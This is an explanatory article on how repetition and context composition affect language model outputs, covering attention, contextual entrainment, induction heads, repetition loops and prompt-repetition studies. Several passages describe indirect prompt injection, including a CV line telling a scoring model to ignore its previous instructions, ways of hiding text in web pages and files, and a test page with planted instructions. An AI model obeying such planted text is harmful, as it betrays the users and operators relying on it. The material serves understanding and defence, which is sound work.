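# How repeated and composed context affects language model outputs

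## What is in a language model's input, and how does it shape the output?

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants, document summarisers and AI search tools all use these models. Any information a model did not learn in training must come from its input, which consists of instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's question, any documents, and the model's own answer so far. Together, these are the model's context.

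Context composition is the make-up and arrangement of the text in a model's input, including how many times a passage appears, the order of the passages, how many documents they are split into, and what text surrounds them. A web page that contains one paragraph five times is a different input from a page that contains it once, and it may lead to a different summary. Repetition could give a text more influence without giving it enough to decide the output, though people often treat these as the same question.

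### Tokens and the context window

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small program splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Common short words are usually one token, and rarer words are split into several. For example, in *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B two sentences about national languages, the second unfinished. One of the model's top candidates for the next token was "Cast", the first piece of "Castilian".

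Sample output in OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models shows "2 + 2 = 4." as eight token numbers: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The digit 2 is number 17 both times. Similarly, a paragraph that appears five times becomes the same sequence of numbers five times, except that a token at either edge may differ depending on the adjacent text.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes the model's own response in that total, and compares the window to working memory, in contrast to the far larger body of text used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's most capable model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so that input limit is about 2,300 pages. A summariser using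 such a model will rarely have to drop a repeated paragraph to make the input fit.

### Attention and logits

Inside the network each token becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The network then updates these vectors layer by layer, and attention is the operation that carries information from one token to another. For the token at position i, an attention operation computes a score s for every position j up to and including i. It turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the information v that each position offers:

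weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)), summed over all k ≤ i

result(i) = Σ weight(i, j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i

Attention weights sum to one, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the others. If ten passages in the context had equal scores, each would get 10% of the weight. With four more copies of one passage, its five copies would together get 5/14, or about 36%, and every other passage would fall to about 7%. Real scores are far from equal, though. Training shapes them, and a single attention operation can put nearly all its weight on one token. A large model also runs many of these operations in parallel in each of dozens of layers. Influence therefore can't be calculated from the number of copies alone, and researchers have to measure it.

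The sum also includes only earlier positions, so the vectors for a document's tokens can depend on instructions before the document but not on a question after it. The network computes the same vectors for the first copy of a paragraph whether or not four more copies follow. Repetition can therefore affect the output only through the later copies or the text after them.

At the end of the context the network produces a logit z, a score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

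p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u in the vocabulary

The program that runs the model then picks the most likely token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. So when the model writes the second sentence of a summary, the first sentence is already part of its input.

Under the softmax formula, context can also make a token much more likely without making it likely enough to appear often. Suppose something in the context adds 3 to one token's logit and leaves the others unchanged. This multiplies the token's odds by about 20. A token that started at 0.1% rises to about 2%, so readers will still almost never see it, while one that started at 40% rises to about 93%. The effect of the same logit increase on the output therefore depends on how likely the token already was.

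### How a summariser or a search tool builds its input

A summariser is an ordinary program that calls a language model. The company that operates it writes standing instructions, such as "Summarise the document in one neutral paragraph". The user adds a request and a link. The program fetches the page, uses an extractor to turn it into plain text, and joins the instructions, request and page text into one sequence of tokens.

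*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs (2025)* describes a test summariser built around two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B IT. Both models received the full HTML source of each page as well as the text visible in a browser, so an ordinary visible sentence normally appeared in the input twice, even if nobody deliberately repeated it.

Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step before the model answers. The system searches a collection of documents, usually split into short passages, and puts the passages that best match the user's question into the context. The user may never have opened any of these documents. If five websites carry the same press release, the search may well return all five copies unless the operator filters out duplicates.

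The program puts role markers around the parts to distinguish them. These special tokens label a stretch of text as the operator's, the user's, the model's own, or the output of a tool such as a web search. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who work with open models, emphasizes that a chat is still one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. The sequence usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's reply. According to the guide, if this marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

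OpenAI's documentation gives a complete example of a model's input as a single string. The string contains, in order, a system message, the developer's instructions, a user's question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's working notes and its call to a weather service, the service's reply (sunny, 20 degrees), and the marker for the assistant's next message. If a summariser fetched a web page through a tool, the page would appear in the same place as the weather report.

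The markers have no common standard. The same role corresponds to entirely different token sequences in different model families, so *The Self-Correction Illusion (2026)*, which compared how models respond to identical text under different role labels, had to record the markers for each model. Developers also decide what a document counts as. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report (2025)* describes two options for a task that comes with input text. The developers could treat the instruction as a system prompt and the text as the user's words, or treat the instruction as the user's words and the text as contextual material. They chose the second option and gave the text its own role label.

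Any protection the labels give depends on what the model has learned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)*, a textbook-style introduction, describes them as delimiters that the model learns to parse. The same network, with the same parameters, processes the operator's instructions and the stranger's web page, and attention runs across both. OpenAI lists an order of priority for its models when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. But *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, because they only predict the next token.

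These two positions are compatible. Training can make a model favour the operator's text most of the time, even though nothing in the architecture stops a low-ranked passage from affecting the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from the style and meaning of a passage as well as from the markers.

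### One page, five copies

In an invented example, a local news site runs a 1,200-token article about a plan to close a bridge. One 80-token paragraph contains the claim that the closure will cost nearby shops £4 million a year. The page's HTML source includes this paragraph five times: once in the article, three times in blocks hidden by the page's styling, and once in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display.

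The cause may be innocent, since sites sometimes keep a second copy of a text for small screens, but it may also be deliberate. *PhantomLint (2025)*, which presents a detector for hidden prompts, lists ways to hide text in a page, such as matching its colour to the background or setting its opacity to zero.

A person who opens the page sees the paragraph once, but the text the model gets depends on the extractor. MDN's *Node*, reference documentation for web programmers, distinguishes two standard ways for a script to take text out of a page. One is textContent, which returns the text of every element, and the other is innerText, which respects the styling and leaves out hidden elements. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, reports that every extractor he tried behaved like textContent, in that it kept the text in the page's elements and ignored the styling. The extractors also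 dropped comments and image descriptions.

| What takes the text from the page | Copies of the paragraph |
|---|---|
| A person with a browser | 1 |
| An extractor that respects styling (innerText) | 1 |
| An extractor that ignores styling (textContent) | 4 |
| The raw HTML source | 5 |
| Raw HTML plus visible text, as in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* | 6 |

With an extractor that ignores styling, the page text grows to 1,440 tokens, and 320 of them, or 22%, come from copies of the one paragraph. For the human reader, that paragraph made up under 7% of the text. A model could in principle point out the repetition, since the copies are in its input. But without the styling, the input doesn't show that three of the copies were invisible or explain why they were there.

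With Office files, what a person sees and what the model receives can differ even more. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, breaks extraction into three decisions: which parts of the file to include, how to interpret stored values, and how to order text that a page or slide arranges in two dimensions. Li tested ten widely used extractors and found 19 kinds of location where at least one picked up content that a person cannot see, and 12 where at least one dropped visible content. Moving the text boxes on a slide very slightly can swap the order in which the model receives them, even though the slide looks the same. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read (2026)* found comparable differences in PDFs, some caused by fonts and reading order without any hidden paragraphs.

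Applications could avoid much of this by giving the model an image of the page, but they mostly don't. Cost is an obvious reason, since Li puts the price of extracting text at roughly a hundredth of the price of using an image.

### What can vary, and what counts as an effect

Four features of the input containing the bridge page could change the model's summary of it. The first is the number of copies. The second is their placement, since they might be at the top or the bottom, in one document or spread over five search results. The third is the input's length and what else it contains. Four copies in a short article may have a different effect from four copies among 900,000 tokens of council minutes. The fourth is who wrote the page. If neither the user nor the operator wrote it, it is an untrusted document, and its author may want a particular summary. Authorship is hard to study because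 the only evidence of it in the tokens is the role marker and any claims in the text about its origin.

"Changing the summary" needs splitting up as well, because experiments measure at least three different outcomes.

The weakest effect is that a token becomes more likely. When Niu and colleagues put the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, the probability of "Promotion" as the answer went up. This is an example of what they call contextual entrainment. The word contains no claim for the model to accept and no instruction for it to follow. On the bridge page, the corresponding effect would be a higher probability for the token "4" after the words "will cost shops £".

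A stronger outcome is that a claim is "believed", which is shorthand for the output stating the claim as fact or relying on it. Li's tests isolate this outcome well because the files contain no instructions. In one example, a spreadsheet stores a budget of 1,000,000, but a number format makes Excel display it as $1,000. Common extractors pass on the stored figure. Li counted an attack as successful only if the response adopted the planted reading without noting any discrepancy. Number formats misled all four chat assistants and three of the four coding agents in at least nine trials out of ten. The budget example involved no repetition. One copy is enough when nothing in the input contradicts it, so a planted claim may succeed for reasons other than the number of copies.

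The third outcome is that the model obeys an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. This is indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in a document so that a model reading it will follow it. To detect whether the model obeyed, a researcher has to check what the system did. A shift in probabilities or a repeated phrase in the answer is not enough.

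A small test by Saxton shows that planted text can appear in a model's answer without leading to false claims or unwanted actions. In September 2026 he published a fake council page about bin collections, with a visible subscription price of £52 and six planted instructions, one of which asked the model to tell him that the subscription was free. Four of the six, including that one, got through extraction. He then asked his own home system about the bins by three routes. All three answers gave the price as £52 and included a warning that listed the four instructions as untrusted text. When Saxton checked afterwards, he found no new file, task, email or agent. Counting planted words in the answers would therefore have shown an effect, while checking for false claims or unwanted actions would have shown none. Three runs on one person's system cannot give a success rate for such attacks.

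## Why does text in the input reappear in the output?

Part of the reason is contextual entrainment, the extra probability a token gains just from being in the input. Niu and colleagues measured it in five models by putting different short texts before questions with known answers.

### Contextual entrainment

The questions came from a dataset of simple facts, such as capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit. The researchers recorded each model's scores for the question alone and again with a context before it. They tracked the correct token and a distractor, a wrong answer that appears in the context.

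One question was "Greece is located in", whose correct answer is Europe. A related context gives the same kind of fact about something else, such as "Japan is in Asia". An irrelevant context gives a different kind of fact, such as "Bananas are yellow". A random context is a single token drawn from a large collection of English text, such as "Promotion". A counterfactual context is a related one with a false answer, such as "Japan is in Africa".

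The distractor became a more likely answer in every condition. Even "Promotion" became more likely as an answer to where Greece is. The table shows averages across all kinds of fact for Llama-3.1-8B, first without the context and then with it.

| Context | Distractor's logit | Distractor's probability | Correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 8.9 → 13.0 | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
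| Irrelevant fact | 3.1 → 8.0 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random token | 3.2 → 7.2 | 0.034% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The random tokens are the best evidence that the effect is partly mechanical, because no fact or rule of grammar makes "Promotion" a better answer. But meaning still affects the size of the effect. "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia".

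Related contexts also made the correct answer more likely. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B ranked "love" and "football" highest. When a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia came first, the model ranked "Spanish" highest. The added sentence showed what kind of answer was needed without containing the answer itself.

Logits are awkward to compare between inputs, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A cleaner measure of entrainment is the token's log-probability with the context minus its log-probability without it:

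Δ(w) = log p(w | c, q) − log p(w | q)

Here w is the token, c is the context and q is the question. With natural logarithms, a token whose probability rises from 0.034% to 0.35% scores about 2.3, and one whose probability falls from 38% to 34% scores about −0.1.

### Switching off the responsible heads

An attention head is one of the attention operations that run in parallel in a layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads across its layers. To find the heads responsible for entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave each head a switch that replaces its output with zero when turned off. They then trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct token's logit and the distractor's, with a penalty for each head turned off.

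For questions about capital cities, this search picked out 36 heads. Turning them off moved the distractor's average rank among possible next tokens from about 37th to about 1,290th, much closer to its rank of about 1,757th without context. The context still helped the correct token, so the useful and harmful effects of a context are at least partly separable. Turning the heads off only slightly reduced performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation.

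The selected heads vary with the type of question and between runs of the search, so they are not a fixed copying component. The search found 30 heads for questions about national languages and 110 for questions about which company makes a product. When the researchers repeated the capital-city search five times, each run selected between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had selected. This overlap is far above the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but it also means that many different sets of heads will work. Niu and colleagues suggest that the heads may belong to a larger circuit, or that other components can take over their work.

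### From tokens to sentences

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the measurement to whole sentences and 26 models. In its example, the context is "Paris is part of France." and the question is "Which country is Tokyo in?" Liu and Chu measured how much the context raised the probability of "Paris is part of France." as the reply.

The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the sentence's earlier tokens already in place. Liu and Chu averaged the change over the L tokens of the sentence s:

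Δ(s) = (1/L) · Σ [log p(s(i) | c, q, s(1)…s(i−1)) − log p(s(i) | q, s(1)…s(i−1))]

Each token's natural-log probability rose by about 2.0 on average across six models, which multiplies its probability by roughly 7.5. Over a six-token sentence, that compounds to a factor of about 180,000. A sentence about Paris may still be an improbable reply, because it was a very strange answer to begin with.

The token-level account explains the results so far: if every token in the context gains probability, a sentence made of those tokens does too. But it doesn't explain why some sentences absent from the context also gained probability. When Liu and Chu also tested opinions on social and political topics, a statement of opinion in the context raised the probability of the opposing statement. It even raised replies that neither appeared in the prompt nor matched the question, by 0.4 to 0.6 per token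 in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest.

Verbatim copying, by contrast, weakened with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the gain for the context sentence itself fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models extract more of a context's topic and style and favour text that resembles it. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the trend and did not trace it inside the models.

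The effect of size on false statements is less clear. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from an older family, Cerebras-GPT, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the logit boost from a random token rose from 0.82 to 1.97, while the boost from a false answer to the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", fell from 9.69 to 2.30. Liu and Chu, however, found that entrainment to false sentences rose slightly with size in newer models. The two experiments differ in their models, their measures and whether they score a token or a sentence, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

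### Induction heads

The best-known copying mechanism in language models is the induction head, which completes the pattern A B … A with B. In the context "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", A is "cat" and B is "sat", so the induction head completes the pattern with "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads in 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

1. In an early layer, one attention head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before it.
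2. The last token in the context is the second "cat". In a later layer, a second head looks for positions with a record of "cat", and so puts most of its attention weight on "sat".
3. That second head, the induction head, raises the logit of the token it attended to. "Sat" becomes a more likely next token.
4. If the model produces "sat", the same process points to "on", then to "the", and so on through the sentence.

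The circuit needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit.

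"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that induction heads may be behind most in-context learning, which it defines as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. Switching off the induction heads in small models greatly reduced this ability, which is causal evidence, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

Nobody has shown that entrainment heads and induction heads are the same, and the behaviours differ. An induction head promotes B only after A occurs again, but "Promotion" gained probability without any such trigger. Niu and colleagues also point out that induction copying largely does not depend on meaning, while false statements cause more entrainment than true ones. And if their 36 heads were the model's main induction heads, switching them off would probably have hurt performance more on tasks that the model learns from examples in the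 prompt. The two groups could still overlap, because Niu and colleagues did not report running the repeated-sequence test on their heads. Kukreja and colleagues call random-token copying consistent with induction heads, but they did not examine any heads.

The experiments also do not fully separate entrainment from induction. One of Niu and colleagues' related contexts is "On the inside, bananas are white", and the question after it ends with "They are". Because "are" is repeated, an induction head would promote "white". The sentence-level measure has the same problem at almost every token. For example, after "Paris is part of", induction predicts "France". Only the random-token condition isolates entrainment reasonably well.

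### Repetition loops

Each token a model generates becomes part of its context, so a model can also copy its own output. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) measured repetition in passages of up to 200 tokens generated by GPT-2 Large. When each token chosen was the most likely one, 74% of the passages ended in a loop, meaning a phrase occurring at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28% for human text. The probability of a phrase rose with each repetition for most phrases tested, even randomly sampled ones.

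Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement directly in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Across three sets of sentences, a single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further copies raised the probability almost steadily until it leveled off.

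Sentences that started out more probable gained probability faster as they were repeated. A program that always picks the most likely token is therefore prone to repeating itself, because it produces probable sentences. Once it writes one, the sentence's presence in the context makes a repeat more likely, and each repeat makes the next more likely still.

The cause of this tendency is still disputed. Sentences repeated back to back made up only 0.02% of the human text in Xu and colleagues' training set, so their model had few loops to imitate. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation. In the first, the cause is repetition in the training text. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on data with different amounts of repetition and found that more repetitive data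 led to more repetitive output. In the second, the cause is copying circuits in the trained network. The two are compatible, since training data shapes the circuits.

Choosing tokens at random reduces repetition loops, but a common way of doing it can make a loop impossible to leave. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling (also called top-p), which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%. It cut loops in GPT-2 Large to 0.36%. However, if the next token of a loop has a probability of 95%, it reaches the 90% threshold alone and the program discards every alternative. When this happens at every token of the repeated phrase, the loop cannot end. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, fed repeated text to eleven open models and found that 71% to 100% of the sampled phrases were still locked in this way over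 the last ten repetitions. None were locked when the program drew from all tokens.

Current open models still loop, at rates that depend heavily on the task. Chen and Wang found that, with default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of responses to prose prompts and Llama-3.1-8B in 7%. When the prompts asked for structured output, the rates rose to 21% and 16%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), which gave models almost no instructions, reports degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of outputs. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

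Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can repeat themselves much more. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested them on problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With little or no randomness in choosing tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Both had learned from the outputs of a larger model. In another family, a small model looped in 30% of responses, while the model it had learned from looped in 4%.

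Pipis and colleagues see errors in learning as a key cause of loops. If a model hasn't learned the hard step that would move a proof forward, it repeatedly takes an easy one, such as restating a known fact. Self-reinforcement then amplifies the repetition. More randomness removed most of the loops, but the small models' responses were still longer than their teacher model's, so the underlying errors probably remained. The rates in these studies may not carry over to the largest commercial models, because Pipis and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Chen and Wang tested models with at most 9 billion.

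Loops are also a poor guide to how a model summarises a repetitive page. Xu and colleagues measured probabilities after the repeated sentence had already begun again. In summarisation, other text usually follows the copies, and the model then starts a sentence of its own. The copies may still affect that sentence, but these experiments do not show by how much.

### When a higher probability changes the answer

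If a program always picks the most likely token, its answer changes only when the distractor becomes more likely than the leading token. This depends on the initial gap between them as well as the boost. The next table contains Niu and colleagues' averages for Llama-3.1-8B with related contexts. The gap is the correct token's logit minus the distractor's.

| Kind of fact | Gap without context | Rise in distractor's logit | Gap with context |
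|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 10.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Headquarters of a company | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Continent of a landmark | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Fruit colours had the smallest boost of the four but ended up closest to a wrong answer, because the model's predictions for them were already uncertain. Entrainment was strong for capital cities but mostly harmless. In the test of the 36 heads, the correct token ranked first on average whether the heads were on or off.

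Context does change answers in some experiments. When Liu and Chu let six models answer freely, the models averaged 74% accuracy without context. A true sentence about something else, like the one about Paris, lowered this to 56%. A false sentence about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered it to 47%. But the false sentence supplies an answer, so a model that replies "France" may be relying on the claim rather than just repeating a token. The true sentence lowered accuracy much less in models with instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Two of the three lost 6 to 7 points and the third lost nothing.

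Liu and Chu's attempt to remove entrainment suggests that it explains only part of the lost accuracy. On their test questions, adding a true sentence to the context lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. They then switched off the heads that their search selected for each kind of fact, which cut entrainment from 2.02 to 0.05 but raised accuracy with the context only to 62.1%. Switching off the heads caused some of the shortfall, because it also lowered accuracy on questions without any context to 70.7%. Even so, with measured entrainment close to zero, accuracy was still almost 9 points lower with the context than without it.

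For the bridge page, entrainment doesn't predict whether the summary will mention costs, or whether it will present the £4 million as a fact or as somebody's claim.

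## What changes when the same text appears twice, thirty times or a thousand times?

Most of the entrainment experiments used a single copy of each context. Adding copies doesn't simply multiply the effect. A second copy of a whole question tends to make a model's answer more accurate. A word can be less likely to appear in the next sentence after thirty copies than after three. A thousand copies of a false answer often overturn a small model's correct answer.

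### Two copies of the whole prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek test questions either once or twice in a row, and told the models not to reason first. Each model took ten tests. Six came from three sets of multiple-choice questions, each run once with the question before the answer options and once with the options first. Two were sets of mathematics problems, and the researchers invented the other two.

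The doubled prompt did significantly better in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Leviathan and colleagues used a lenient significance threshold of 10%, but chance can't explain a result this lopsided. If doubling had no effect, we would expect up to about seven significant differences, roughly half of them losses.

Repeating the prompt probably helps because a token's vectors can't depend on later text. In a doubled prompt, the second copy of the options comes after a complete copy of the question, even when the options come first. Every part of the prompt therefore has a copy that can draw on every other part. Two results support this explanation. The gains were larger when the options came first, and padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

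The most extreme improvement came on one of the two invented tests, in which the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. When the model first reads the names, nothing in the context indicates that their positions matter. Including the prompt twice raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. Leviathan and colleagues designed both invented tests to show repetition at its best, and these tests make up 14 of the 70 comparisons, so the typical benefit is much smaller. A third copy often raised accuracy much further on the invented tests but made little difference on most of the others.

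The benefit almost disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Doubling the prompt then won 5 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often starts by restating the prompt, in which case the model writes its own second copy. They ran all these tests in February and March 2025, on models that are now several generations old.

Doubling a prompt also repeats every passage equally, so each keeps the same share of the input. The experiment therefore shows that a second reading can help a model use its context, but it doesn't show that a repeated passage gains weight against passages that appear once. On the bridge page, the later copies of the paragraph can draw on any article text that comes before them, and the paragraph also takes up a larger share of the input.

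### Choosing which tokens to repeat

Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, asked how much of the prompt a model needs to see again. Their method repeats only the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict. The measure is a token's surprisal, which is high when the earlier text gave the token a low probability:

surprisal(i) = −log p(t(i) | t(1)…t(i−1))

The idea is that repeating a predictable token adds little, because the surrounding text already implies it. Computing surprisal exactly would take an extra pass through the whole model, so the researchers trained a small network to estimate which tokens are most surprising from the vectors in an intermediate layer. The program then copies about 15% of the prompt's tokens to the end, after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens".

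In one example, a question describes Wyoming farmers who hunt the hawks that prey on their chickens, and asks what is likely to happen next. The added tokens included "Wyoming", "chickens", "hunted", "mice" and "replace". In the bridge paragraph, £4 million would be a likely choice, because it is hard to predict from the words before it.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. MMLU is one of the seven tests in the average and covers a wide range of academic subjects. The last column is the average number of prompt tokens whose vectors the model must keep in memory while it answers.

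| Input | Average accuracy | Accuracy on MMLU | Prompt tokens in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt once | 66.9% | 62.5% | 236 |
| Prompt twice | 68.5% | 60.3% | 471 |
| Prompt once plus selected tokens | 68.3% | 63.2% | 280 |

Repeating a small part of the prompt produced nearly all of the average gain. Repeating random or highly predictable tokens helped much less, so the choice of tokens matters. Repeating the selected tokens without the added instruction to pay attention also helped less, so some of the gain may come from telling the model that certain words are important rather than from showing it those words again.

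Full repetition lowered accuracy on MMLU, both here and in Google's Gemma 4 E4B, where it fell from 74.0% to 72.9%. Leviathan and colleagues' finding of no losses therefore doesn't carry over to these small models. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the extra length may itself do some harm. On tests with about 16,000 tokens of context, full repetition made no difference to Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, and repeating only the selected tokens raised it by less than one percentage point. These figures all come from single runs, so the smallest differences could be noise.

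### Up to thirty copies of a word

In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated single nouns up to 30 times and measured how likely the same noun was to come next. Wang measured this either immediately after the repetitions, as in "river river river", or after a full stop and the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

Immediately after the block, the word's probability rose and leveled off by about 20 copies. An induction head would produce this pattern, since "river" has followed "river" many times. Wang ran this version on only three models, to check that ordinary copying still worked.

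In the new sentence, the probability usually rose to an early peak and then fell. The table gives averages over about 250 nouns for five of the 13 open models that Wang tested.

| Model | Highest probability | Copies at the peak | Probability at 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.3% | 3 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4% | 5 | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5% | 5 | 6.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.8% | 10 | 4.2% |
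| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.1% | 30 | 10.1% |

Wang reports a decline in all 13 models, but the statistic behind that count can't be negative. For each noun, it takes the highest probability at any number of copies, subtracts the probability at 30 copies, and divides the result by the highest. A noun can therefore count as a decline even if its probability rises overall with small fluctuations. The average curves are better evidence, and they turned down before 30 copies in every model except SmolLM2-1.7B. In one of those 12 models, Phi-3.5-mini, the word's probability never got much above 0.1%, so its fall means little in practice.

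The wording of the new sentence also matters. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average curve turned down after only one of the five openings Wang tried, "The word I keep thinking about is". After the other four, such as "The topic was", the curve was still at its highest at 30 copies. In Spanish, Chinese, German and French, 30 of 42 average curves turned down. The rise and fall is common in these models but does not always occur.

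### What causes the fall

To find out what drives the effect, Wang replaced the 30 copies with other text in four models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Text before the new sentence | Probability of the word |
|---|---|
| 30 copies of the word | 6.2% |
| 3 copies of the word | 12.1% |
| 30 words with related meanings | 1.2% |
| 30 random nouns | under 0.1% |
| 30 copies of "table" | under 0.1% |
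| Nothing | under 0.1% |

The extra copies weakened the boost, but the word was still far more likely after 30 copies than after none. The related words raised the combined probability of the word's synonyms to 15.4%, compared with 0.3% for 30 copies of the word itself. Repeating a word therefore makes that exact word more likely but has very little effect on words with similar meanings.

These replacements explain the rise better than the fall. Four of them remove the word completely, so there is no boost left to decline. Thirty copies might still do worse than 3 just because the input is longer. A fair test would be to state the word a fixed number of times and add increasing amounts of unrelated text.

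Wang ran a similar test. The prompt stated that the answer was a certain word, then gave a block of up to 30 words, and then asked for the answer. The rise and fall did not appear when the block consisted of random nouns or copies of "table". When it consisted of copies of the answer, three of the four models showed a decline of 6% to 14% from each word's peak, compared with 42% to 69% for all four models in the main experiment. This is reasonable evidence that exact repetition causes the fall, and that stating the answer plainly once prevents most of it.

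The decline might also occur because a different word fits the new sentence better. A person who has written "river" 30 times and then starts "I want to mention" probably has something else to mention. Wang therefore tested openings that the repeated word would naturally complete, such as "The word repeated above is". The average curve still peaked before 30 copies in all four models, and for OLMo-2-7B the decline was larger than with the ordinary openings.

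Wang also measured how much attention went from the end of the prompt to the repeated block in the last layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the block's share grew from 11% at 3 copies to 47% at 30, while the word's probability fell by half. The share also grew in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, but much less in ModernBERT-large, which fills in blanks and can attend in both directions. These measurements show that a passage can receive more attention while its words become less likely to appear, but they cover only ten words and are correlational, so they don't explain the fall in probability.

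### Why more attention has a limited effect

The attention formula shows how this is possible. Suppose that each copy of a passage has weight 1 in some attention head, and that all the other text has a total weight of W. The share that goes to N copies is

share(N) = N / (N + W)

With W = 10, one copy gets 1/11 of the attention, or 9%. Ten copies get 50%, and 100 copies get 91%.

This formula closely matches Wang's figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the other text weighs as much as 32 copies, the formula gives the block 9%, 14%, 24%, 38% and 48% of the attention at 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 copies. Wang measured 11%, 14%, 24%, 38% and 47%. The fit is much worse for Qwen2.5-7B, where the block's share rose from 6% at 3 copies to 21% at 10 and only 29% at 30. Softmax fixes only the total attention over the whole context, so the block's share should grow as copies are added. Wang instead compares the growth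 with a fixed amount of attention divided among the copies, which would keep the block's share constant.

A growing share still has a limited effect, because the head's output is a weighted average. An average can't go beyond the largest value that goes into it. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the head acts directly on the logit of the answer in the repeated text. The repeated passage has a value of +2 and everything else has a value of −1:

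output(N) = (2N − 10) / (N + 10)

Suppose also that the rest of the network gives the original answer a fixed lead in logits. The repeated answer gets the higher logit only if the head's output exceeds that lead.

| Copies | Share of attention | Head's output | Winner if the lead is 1 | Winner if the lead is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | −0.73 | Original | Original |
| 10 | 50% | 0.50 | Original | Original |
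| 100 | 91% | 1.73 | Repeated | Original |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.97 | Repeated | Original |

The answer changes at the 21st copy if the lead is 1, but never changes if the lead is 2.5, even though the copies end up with almost all of the attention. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds only 0.24 to the output. If the copies instead added up like independent evidence, with each contributing another 0.1 to the logit, 1,000 copies would contribute 100 and overcome any realistic lead.

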